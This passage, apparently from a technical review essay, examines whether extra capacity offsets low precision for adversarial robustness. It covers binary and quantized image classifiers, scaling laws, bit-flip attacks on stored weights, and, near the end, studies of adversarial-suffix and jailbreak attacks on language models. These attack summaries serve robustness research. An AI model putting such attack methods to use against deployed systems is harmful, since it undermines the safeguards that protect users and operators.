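Gui and colleagues ran ATMC with 32-bit and 8-bit entries on four image datasets, using a 34-layer network with 21 million weights for CIFAR-10. At the same file size, the 8-bit version can keep four times as many non-zero entries. Under heavy compression, it was at least as robust as the 32-bit version, and it could shrink further. On CIFAR-10, this held for PGD with ε at 2 and 8 as well as the 4 used in training.

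Their measure of size favors the 8-bit version because it counts the bits of each non-zero entry but not the bits that record its position. If 1% of the entries are non-zero, recording the positions takes at least about 8 bits per entry. An 8-bit entry then takes about 16 bits in total and a 32-bit entry about 40, so at the same total size the 8-bit version can have about 2.5 times as many non-zero entries, not four times as many. Eight bits is also a mild restriction, so the result may not extend to one or two bits.

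Extra weights may also matter more during training than in the finished network. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews two studies in which large networks pruned to a small size were significantly more robust than networks that were small from the start. Both kinds of network ended up with a comparable number of weights, so the ones that started small were big enough to be robust, but training did not find a robust solution. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network also suggests that the extra weights matter more during training, because it ended up using three of its 32 first-layer filters.

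Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) apply an extreme version of this idea to binary networks in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*. They set each weight of a 34-layer network to +1 or −1 at random and never change it. Instead, they train a score for each weight on PGD inputs, keep the weights with the highest scores and remove the rest. Because no weight has to change sign, the loss of malleability that Galloway and colleagues describe cannot occur in its original form. But keeping a weight is still a yes-or-no decision, so the scores need a straight-through estimator, just as latent weights do.

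Random weights of ±1 made the logits very large, which caused gradients to vanish for correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues fixed this by normalising the logits before the softmax. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes the gradient-free Square attack. The pruned binary networks were more robust than earlier robust binary networks and, on some datasets, than full-precision ones. The final networks contain zeros as well as ±1 and were pruned from a large random network, so this is better evidence that extra capacity helps during the search than that it helps a binary network in use.

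### Extra binary terms instead of extra neurons

A network can also spend additional bits on making each weight finer. Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace each weight matrix with a sum of M binary matrices:

W ≈ α₁B₁ + α₂B₂ + … + α_M B_M

Every B contains only +1 and −1, and training sets the multipliers α. With M = 2, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.1, a weight can be −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 or 0.4. Three terms allow up to eight values and take three bits per weight. Activations can also have several binary terms. Adding terms uses more bits but doesn't widen the layer, which keeps the same number of neurons.

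The 56-layer networks were trained with a fast form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks, then tested against 20-step PGD with ε = 8. The memory figures assume 0.85 million weights, as in these networks, with every layer stored in the stated format.

| Weight terms | Activation terms | Memory | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 3.4 MB | 84.03% | 38.45% | 23.64% |
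| 1 | 1 | 0.11 MB | 75.64% | 44.15% | 27.25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 MB | 77.01% | 51.98% | 25.88% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.53 MB | 75.27% | 50.10% | 27.46% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 MB | 81.65% | 52.02% | 26.70% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.53 MB | 82.01% | 50.71% | 26.56% |

On CIFAR-10, going from one weight term to three raises accuracy under PGD by 7.8 points, but going from three to five lowers it by 1.9. On CIFAR-100, three terms do slightly worse than one. The extra bits don't consistently improve robustness, although Frickenstein and colleagues conclude that more terms improve it after adversarial training.

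Their claim that binary networks with three terms of each kind beat full precision by 13.6 points depends on a weak baseline. Their full-precision network kept only 38.5% accuracy under attack, while Li, Wang and Xin's 56-layer full-precision network kept 50.4% under a similar 20-step attack. Measured against that network, the lead would be under two points. The weaker network's high clean accuracy, 84%, also suggests that the fast training made it less robust than it could have been.

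The binary scores may also be too high. Frickenstein and colleagues argue that binary networks resist PGD because the straight-through estimator gives the attacker a poor approximation of the gradient, which is close to a definition of gradient masking. They say their networks don't mask gradients, because the estimator lets gradients flow, but those gradients can still point in the wrong direction. In *ARBiBench*, an adversarially trained binary network kept most of its accuracy under PGD but lost it under Square, an attack that uses no gradients.

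Their results without adversarial training fit this suspicion. In a 20-layer network with one weight term, raising the number of activation terms from one to seven increased clean accuracy from 84.4% to 89.5% but reduced accuracy under PGD (ε = 2) from 11.1% to 6.5%. More activation terms make the estimator more accurate, which makes the attack stronger.

### Rounding after training and during it

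How a network reaches low precision can matter more than how many weights it has. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) rounded the weights of trained networks to three bits, and the adversarially trained networks degraded most.

| Data | Training | Clean, before | Clean, after | PGD, before | PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 98.97% | 4.38% | 2.63% |
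| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% | 42.69% | 97.77% | 33.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.00% | 47.92% | 2.20% | 11.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.27% | 19.84% | 66.80% | 17.90% |

To explain this, they split the error in a layer's output into parts. If the attacker changes the input x by Δx and rounding changes the weights W by ΔW, the output changes by

W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

Adversarial training reduces the damage from the first term but not the second, which is present even on clean images. Song and colleagues measured the gain of ΔW, the largest factor by which it can magnify an input, and found it above 2 in the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, higher than in the same layer of the other networks. The rounding error in that layer's output can therefore be larger than the layer's input.

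The CIFAR-10 network was a wide residual network, so having many weights did not protect it. But the remaining weights had no chance to adjust to the rounding, so the results do not show that three-bit weights are too coarse for a robust network. Li, Wang and Xin trained networks with even coarser, three-valued weights, and these stayed within a few points of full precision under attack.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares several procedures on one 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, rounding both weights and activations. The table shows accuracy under PGD with ε = 8. In robust transfer learning, the network learns to imitate an adversarially trained one, so training needs no new attacked images.

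| Procedure | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust start, rounded afterwards | 47.84% | 47.74% | 46.58% | 46.43% |
| Robust start, adversarial training with rounding | 48.48% | 47.57% | 47.36% | 46.34% |
| Robust start, transfer learning with rounding | 45.10% | 48.50% | 48.16% | 47.87% |
| Random start, adversarial training with rounding | 45.83% | 46.48% | 46.79% | 46.83% |

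Li, Meng and colleagues highlight their six-bit network trained by transfer learning, which scored 2.07 points higher than the full-precision robust model it started from. Transfer learning accounts for most of that gain, since it also raised the 32-bit network by 1.44 points, and rounding to six bits accounts for the other 0.63. The four-bit network scored 1.33 points below the starting model, and they suggest it may have too little capacity.

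That explanation seems inconsistent with the row above it, where the same network, also with four bits, reached 48.48% after adversarial training with rounding, the highest four-bit score in the table. If four bits can represent that solution, transfer learning failed to find it. Only the networks that started from random weights lost robustness steadily as precision fell, and they lost just one point between 32 bits and four.

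Differences this small could also come from the attack. Rounding the robust model to four bits without further training raised its accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Rounded activations make gradients less exact, so PGD probably missed some adversarial inputs.

At two bits, however, adversarial training with rounding did not converge from any starting point, although ordinary training from random weights reached 87% clean accuracy. Frickenstein and colleagues used the same rounding method at two bits in a 56-layer network, which has about three times as many weights. Their adversarial training converged and reached 46% accuracy under PGD. The smaller network may have lacked the capacity, but the difference could equally be due to their faster, single-step form of adversarial training. Running both forms on a wider 20-layer network would help distinguish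 these explanations.

Song and colleagues report that combining adversarial training with rounding during training worked worse than adversarial training alone, but they give no figures. More recently, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) found the combination useful in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*. They trained networks on 7-step PGD inputs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03.

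| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 78.25% | 74.53% |
| Rounded during training | 71.83% | 68.60% |
| Rounded after training | 65.29% | 62.85% |

Rounding during training cuts the loss under attack from 11.7 points to 5.9. As in the binary ensembles, the gaps on clean and attacked images are about the same size. The scores look far too high, since comparable adversarially trained networks keep 46% to 50% accuracy at almost the same ε. A network trained with rounding but without adversarial training also kept 52.64% under the attack, against 3.21% at full precision, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

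The researchers also trained networks against adversarial patches, small squares of an image that the attacker may change without limit. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels like those used in training fooled the full-precision network 40.4% of the time and the network rounded during training 40.6% of the time. Patches from a four-bit model, which neither network had been trained against, fooled them 62.1% and 71.4% of the time. A low-precision network can thus match a full-precision one against the attack used in training but be about nine points worse against a slightly different attack.

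## Where capacity stops paying even at full precision

On CIFAR-10, extra weights closed part of the gap between binary and full-precision networks, but the full-precision networks also improved as they grew. That improvement levels off at some size. A low-precision network that keeps growing might then catch up, but it will not improve beyond that level if the same limit applies at every precision.

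### Correct answers and stable answers

A network withstands an attack on an image if it classifies the image correctly and no allowed change to the image alters that answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues measured these two conditions separately in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020). They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, even if that class is wrong, so a useless network that gives every image the same class is perfectly stable.

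Adversarial training has to balance the two, and its loss can be written as

clean loss + λ · (loss under attack − clean loss)

With λ = 1, this is the loss under attack, as in Mądry and colleagues' method. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. Wu, Chen and colleagues used TRADES, whose loss has a similar form, to train 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at one, five and ten times the normal width. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

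| Width factor | λ | Clean | Stability | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 5 | 18 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, a value that earlier researchers had tuned on a smaller network, widening the network from five to ten times the normal width roughly quadruples the number of weights but doesn't improve accuracy under attack. The best λ was 9 at normal width, 12 at five times and 18 at ten times. With these values, accuracy under attack was 48.0%, 55.6% and 56.4%, so the first widening gained 7.6 points and the second only 0.8.

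To explain why wide networks need a larger λ, Wu, Chen and colleagues studied fully connected networks with H layers of m neurons whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most on the order of √(mH). This upper limit does not prove that wide networks have steep gradients, but they also measured the gradients during training and found larger ones in wider networks. The result is compatible with the law of robustness, which sets a lower limit on steepness that falls with width. A wide network can be smoother than a narrow one, but training has to make it smoother.

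The stability figures make wide networks look worse than they are. At λ = 6, about 91% of the images that the narrowest network misclassifies count as stable, presumably because the attack pushes the network away from the correct answer, which it already wasn't giving. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer images, so its stability score is lower. Widening did not make correct answers easier to overturn at λ = 6, since the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack is 62.7%, 64.5% and 63.8% at the three widths. With Mądry and colleagues' loss, that share fell with width from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5%, which is the better argument for a larger λ.

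Stronger attacks also shrink the benefit of tuning λ. In the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 gained 2.1 points under PGD, but only 0.5 under a Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.4 under Square. The benefit of width shrank less. Going from five to ten times the normal width, with λ adjusted, gained 1.3 points under Carlini-Wagner and 1.2 under Square, which is still a small gain for four times as many weights.

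If low-precision networks behave the same way, an experiment that widens them without retuning λ will underestimate how much width can help. Retuning takes a lot of compute, but Wu, Chen and colleagues found a way to reduce it. They tune λ on a thin network, record the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and then adjust λ during the wide network's training to maintain that ratio. On their widest network, this matched the result of an exhaustive search and took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

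### Where in the network the weights go

Uniform widening puts most of the new weights in the last layers, where they seem to help least. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from the same 34-layer network at ten times the normal width, which has three stages of five blocks each and 46 million weights. They trained 125 versions on PGD inputs, one for each combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, and tested them with 20-step PGD.

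The standard network ranked 45th, with 51.4% accuracy under attack. The best network had 54.0% accuracy with only 22 million weights, arranged as nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. Some networks with about 20 million weights were more robust than networks with over 80 million. At around 20 million weights, shape alone changed accuracy under attack by up to six points.

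Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it.

| Width factors of the three stages | Weights | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 million | 87.1% | 52.0% |
| 10, 10, 8 | 33.8 million | 87.2% | 52.6% |
| 10, 10, 6 | 24.1 million | 86.8% | 53.6% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 54.3% |
| 10, 10, 2 | 12.7 million | 86.8% | 54.0% |

Cutting the last stage to four times the normal width removed 63% of the weights, barely lowered accuracy on clean images and raised accuracy under attack by over two points. The same cut in either of the first two stages made the network less robust. The last stage is still necessary, since removing it left the network about two points below the standard one.

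Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled the 10, 10, 4 shape up and down.

| Weights | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Enlarging the network from 1.1 to 4.3 million weights raises accuracy under attack by 3.2 points, but enlarging it from 17 to 68 million, also a fourfold increase, raises it by only 0.4. That is less than the 0.7-point difference between the paper's two results for the 17-million-weight network (54.3% and 55.0%). With the original 50,000 training images, accuracy under attack is therefore nearly flat beyond about 17 million weights.

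Li, Wang and Xin trained binary ensembles with 0.27 to 1.35 million weights, the range where full-precision networks also improve quickly as weights are added. Their results cannot show whether a binary network would keep improving beyond 17 million weights or level off at the same accuracy as a full-precision network.

The better shape still helps under stronger attack, but by less. At about 67 million weights, the reshaped network beat a uniformly wide one by 2.3 points under PGD and 0.9 under the stronger AutoAttack. When both networks were trained with TRADES, the lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points.

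Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their results with another upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. If the weights between a layer of a neurons and a layer of b neurons are random, with a Gaussian distribution and standard deviation σ, the expected gain of that layer is at most

(√a + √b) · σ

A full-precision network can offset extra width by using smaller weights. Plain binary weights can't shrink, because their size is always 1. If a similar limit on amplification holds for random signs, it is 20 for a layer with 100 neurons on each side and 40 for one with 400. A multiplier on the weights would cancel this increase, and even without one, a steeper function isn't necessarily easier to fool. The measurements are more informative than the formula. Narrowing the last stage lowered the whole network's measured Lipschitz constant, but narrowing the first stage did not.

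Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, redesigned the residual block and worked out a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. With 500,000 extra training images, their best network was 63.7% accurate under AutoAttack and had half as many weights as earlier robust designs. Huang, Wang and colleagues' reshaped network had reached 61.6% with the same number of extra images.

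Both studies used full-precision networks. If the pattern also applies to binary networks, widening only the early stages, which hold few of the weights, would make better use of memory. The low-precision experiments that varied width mostly widened every layer, so they may have tested one of the less useful ways to add capacity.

### More data makes size pay again

The size at which extra capacity stops helping depends on how many images the network trains on. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences tested with AutoAttack, lists several training methods applied to networks of different sizes. Each row below compares two wide residual networks from the same paper, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

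| Extra training images | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% (46 million weights) | 57.6% (267 million) | 1.4 points |
| 1 million synthetic | 60.7% (36 million) | 64.2% (267 million) | 3.5 points |
| 100 million synthetic | 63.4% (36 million) | 66.1% (267 million) | 2.7 points |

The synthetic images come from generative models. A larger network gains two to three times as much with them as without them, although the increase in size is also somewhat bigger in those rows. The gain is still modest for about seven times as many weights.

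Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million weights, some with a million synthetic images and some with none. Without synthetic images, accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on whether they averaged the weights over the course of training. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and size mattered more. The best accuracy under AutoAttack grew in proportion to

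(training compute)^0.01

so ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, raising 60% to about 61.4%. At that rate, getting from 60% to 70% would take several million times as much computation. But other researchers had already passed 70% by using 50 million synthetic images, so the formula describes one way of spending computation rather than a limit on robustness. Their own best network reached 60.1%, and they could not reproduce a published result of 63.6%.

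Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data together. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. In its simplest form, their scaling law for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding weights shrinks only the first term. Once that term is small, the network is stuck at B/D^β + E, however wide it becomes. The quality of the images affects both B and E, so poor images lower the ceiling as well as slowing progress towards it.

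With good images, the law implies that N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of the available computation. By this standard, the previous record-holding network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. It kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%.

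Their best network has 94 layers at 16 times the normal width and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that this 2024 result was still first on RobustBench in June 2026. Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey of the ranking, gives a higher accuracy of 75.28% for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same trained network. But RobustBench also reports that an attack adapted to that operation lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. Even at the top of the full-precision ranking, an apparent gain can come from testing with an attack that does not suit the network.

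Larger networks and more data have not closed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks either. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The ten most robust networks average 93.7% on clean images, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%.

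Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best network. The exact ceiling could easily be wrong, since it is extrapolated across nearly nine orders of magnitude, but the data already show accuracy approaching it slowly. The law has no term for the number of bits per weight. Fitting it to binary networks would show whether low precision raises only the first term, which extra width can reduce, or also the irreducible term E.

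### Thirty-six models without a gradient attack

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) seems to give model size a much bigger role. The researchers tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights. They measured the effects of size and data separately, and also fitted both at once because larger models usually learn from larger datasets. With both fitted at once, the effect of a tenfold increase in size hardly changed, from 13.4 points to 12.5, while the effect of data fell from 3.2 points to 0.5.

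The attacks range from random colour changes to artistic renditions of the objects. Unlike PGD, they do not use the model's gradients or limit the size of the change. The 36 models had no adversarial training, and ordinary training gives no protection against a strong gradient attack. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test.

The fitted line also cannot hold for all model sizes, because it reaches an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion weights and becomes negative beyond that. The study supports the view that larger models perform better on unusual images, but it does not contradict the small gains from size under AutoAttack.

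### Too little data, the wrong objective and ambiguous labels

Three things besides capacity hold back full-precision networks, and width helps with them to very different degrees.

Width cannot replace missing data. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network already fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, so more weights could have helped little. But more data can require more width. Under the law of robustness, the number of bits a network needs for a smooth fit grows with the number of training examples, and in the RobustBench results, size also matters more when data are plentiful. The main experiments that varied the width of low-precision networks used at most about 60,000 training images. Training binary networks of several widths on tens of millions of synthetic images would be a much better test of whether width compensates for coarse weights, because a shortage of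 data would be less likely to hide the effect.

A poor training objective can waste capacity that a network already has. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) added a term to the adversarial training loss that makes a classifier's internal activations resemble those of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Without synthetic images, this raised a 46-million-weight network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.3% to 57.7% and added no weights to the classifier. The 2.4-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points gained from nearly six times as many weights in the first row of the RobustBench comparison.

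The improvement shrinks as data become plentiful. With 20 million synthetic images, the new term raised a wide residual network's accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%, and with 50 million it raised a transformer's from 71.3% to 72.0%. The new term and the extra images therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit. The choice of diffusion model also matters. When Huang, Chen and Lin used a similar network that had learned to classify noisy images instead of generating them, accuracy fell below that of ordinary adversarial training.

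Width can relieve this limit only indirectly, by reducing the clean accuracy a network loses under a more demanding objective. When Wu, Chen and colleagues raised λ from 6 to 18, the narrowest network lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy and the widest lost 2.7. A binary network might benefit even more from extra width, because it loses more clean accuracy under adversarial training than a full-precision network does, but only if its λ rises along with its width.

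Extra width doesn't help when the attack changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified and showed them to three members of the research team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

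The estimate is rough because it comes from only three people, all from the research team. They also misclassified about one in ten of the same images before the attack, which suggests that about a third of their errors came from images that were hard to recognise anyway. The agreement with the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence. In any case, the binary networks of Li, Wang and Xin kept only 44% to 47% accuracy under iterative FGSM at almost the same ε, and ambiguous labels can explain little of a shortfall that large.

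## Whether the argument carries over to memory bit flips and language models

Every attack discussed so far changes only the input. An attacker may also be able to alter the stored weights, in which case extra capacity helps for a different reason. Language models are another test of the argument, because they have billions of weights and people routinely run them at four or eight bits.

### What one flipped bit does

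In a bit-flip attack, the attacker gains write access to the memory that holds a network and flips a few chosen bits. The usual measure of resistance is the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance.

The damage from one bit flip depends on how much it changes the weight. Computers usually store an 8-bit weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127, and flipping the top bit changes it by 128 steps. A weight of 3 becomes −125, so a connection that hardly mattered becomes one of the strongest in its layer. Flipping a binary weight's only bit turns +1 into −1, which has the same magnitude as every other weight. The damage can be far worse with 32-bit floating-point weights, because flipping one exponent bit can multiply a small weight by 2¹²⁸.

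*RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares three versions of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. Destroying the classifier's accuracy took 28 bit flips with 8-bit weights, 89 with binary weights, and 1,080 when the activations were binary too. Accuracy without any flips fell across the three versions, from 92.7% to 89.0% to 82.3%.

The jump from 89 to 1,080 is surprising because rounding the activations does not change what a flip does to a weight. One likely reason is that the next layer receives only the sign of each sum, so a flip that lowers a sum from 10 to 8 does not affect that layer.

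Gradient masking could also be involved. The attack uses gradients to choose which bits to flip, and binary activations allow only approximate gradients. Rakin and colleagues trained with a smooth substitute for the sign function that becomes steeper during training. By the end, it passes a gradient only where the value before rounding is within 0.14 of zero. If the attack used the same substitute, most neurons passed back no gradient, and a better search might need far fewer than 1,080 flips.

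### Growing channels early in training

To recover the lost accuracy, Rakin and colleagues widen the binary network and learn each layer's width during training. Every candidate channel has a mask that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a channel joins the network when its mask first switches on. As with binary weights, they adjust a real number that determines each mask, but they compute the gradients through a smooth, slightly random version of the switch. The widths settle early, after which the researchers discard the channels that are off and train the remaining network's weights without masks.

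The table shows the results for ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues stopped the attack at 5,000 flips, which they estimate would take about seven months on real hardware.

| Data | Network | Weight bits | Clean accuracy | Flips | Accuracy after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 89 million | 93.7% | 17 | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary | 11 million | 90.1% | 5,000 | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary, grown | 23 million | 92.9% | 5,000 | 51.3% |
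| CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 91 million | 75.2% | 23 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Binary | 11 million | 66.1% | 5,000 | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Binary, grown | 40 million | 72.3% | 5,000 | 54.2% |
| ImageNet | 8-bit | 94 million | 69.1% | 13 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Binary | 12 million | 51.9% | 5,000 | 4.3% |
| ImageNet | Binary, grown | 73 million | 60.9% | 5,000 | 37.1% |

On ImageNet, growing the binary network recovers about half of the clean accuracy lost to binarization. After an attack flips 5,000 bits, the grown network's accuracy falls from 60.9% to 37.1%, while the original binary network's falls from 51.9% to 4.3%. The grown network has about six times as many weights as the original, but it uses only a fifth of the memory of a full-precision ResNet-18.

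### Why width helps against flips

An attacker who perturbs an image can shift every input to a neuron, but one who flips bits can make only a limited number of flips. Each flip matters less in a wider layer, for the same reason that it makes a finer adjustment during training. The 5,000 flips on ImageNet alter 0.043% of the original binary network's weights but only 0.007% of the grown network's. Altering 0.043% of the grown network's weights would take about 31,000 flips.

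This dilution requires neither adversarial training nor a more intricate decision boundary, which were the reasons for expecting width to help against perturbed images. It also works at any precision. In the binary 20-layer network, growth multiplied the number of weights by seven and raised the flips needed from 1,080 to 2,519, a factor of 2.3. In an 8-bit version, 16 times the capacity raised the number from 20 to 49, a factor of about 2.5. Most of the resistance comes from the binary format. The grown binary network and the ordinary 8-bit one take up almost the same memory (1.94 and 2.16 million bits), yet the binary one withstands over a hundred times as many flips.

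Dilution does not protect every layer. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights no matter how many filters the layer has, so each bit flip changes the filter as much in a wide network as in a narrow one.

Extra weights also give the attacker more weights to choose from. When the attack had to push every image into one chosen class, the grown 20-layer network failed after 226 flips, fewer than the 529 that the original binary network withstood. Growth did help ResNet-18 against this attack, raising the number of flips from 1,545 to 3,983. *T-BFA* (2020) describes a related problem in 8-bit networks. An attacker who wants to change the answers for one class and leave the others intact can do so more easily in a larger network, because it has more capacity to satisfy both aims.

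*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that chooses which bits to flip without any training data, and reports that it gets around several defences, including binarisation. A binary network that survives 5,000 flips chosen by one search method may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

### An exchange rate between bits and weights

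A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and its loss measures how poorly it does so. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits to find out how many extra weights make up for coarser ones. They express the answer as an effective parameter count. A model with N weights of P bits each performs like a full-precision model with

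N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

weights, where γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. This number replaces N in the ordinary scaling law, which has the same form as the one for image classifiers.

The fitted constants, which include a small offset that the formula above leaves out, make an 8-bit weight worth about 0.93 of a full-precision weight, a 4-bit weight 0.70 and a 3-bit weight 0.56. For ordinary loss, extra weights therefore compensate for low precision. A model with 4-bit weights needs about 44% more of them to match a 16-bit model, but it still takes up only 36% as much memory.

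The law of robustness counts all bits equally, but here extra bits of precision have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 16 bits per parameter doubles the memory but raises the effective parameter count by only about 7%.

Making up for low precision takes an even larger model when activations and stored attention values are rounded too, because each increases the required size by its own factor and the factors multiply. Kumar and colleagues estimate that training everything below four bits would require a model more than four times as large. For a fixed amount of training computation, they estimate that the best precision is 7 to 8 bits.

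These figures depend on the training method and the number format. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that trains stably even with one-bit weights and activations, and it moves the best trade-off to about four bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the existing law fits floating-point formats poorly. But *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the basic idea of an effective parameter count for models with very few bits per weight.

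Kumar and colleagues measured only ordinary loss, so their exchange rate may not hold under attack. Fitting the same formula to the loss on attacked inputs would test this. If a 4-bit weight were worth much less than 0.70 on those inputs, a model with enough extra weights for ordinary use would still have too few under attack.

Size also helps when a model is rounded after training. In Kumar and colleagues' fit, the added loss is proportional to

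D^0.51 / N^0.34

where D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many weights cut the damage by about 55%, while ten times as much data roughly triples it. They suggest that more training packs more information into each weight, so that rounding destroys more.

Results on arithmetic problems fit this pattern. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), reducing precision from 8 to 4 bits lowered a 32-billion-weight model's accuracy from 73.1% to 72.7%, but a 0.5-billion-weight model's from 21.3% to 12.8%. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Its largest model, with 20 billion weights, lost up to 57.4% of its accuracy, while two models with 7 and 8 billion weights lost almost none. However, the largest model used a different rounding procedure, which may have been tuned only on English text.

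### Larger language models under attack

Without adversarial training, larger language models are not reliably harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models of many sizes into text classifiers and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to each input. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million weights and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing word lengths.

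Adversarial training improved models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. Large and small models improved in proportion, so a larger model that started ahead kept its lead but didn't widen it. All of the models learned, unlike Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks, perhaps because even the smallest language model had millions of weights.

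Size helped more when the attack changed after training. When the added string moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from more computation. When both double their computation, the attacker gains more at every model size tested. This advantage shrinks as models grow, and would eventually reverse if the trend continued.

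Two papers also find the benefit of size uncertain. Across seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded in 62.0% of attempts on a model with 7 billion weights and 30.8% on one with 3 billion. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights multiplied the computation needed for one attack by 19.8, but for another by only 2.7. The larger model takes about 14 times as much computation per token, so most of the 19.8-fold increase may come from the extra computation in each attempt rather than from more attempts.

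### Code models before and after rounding

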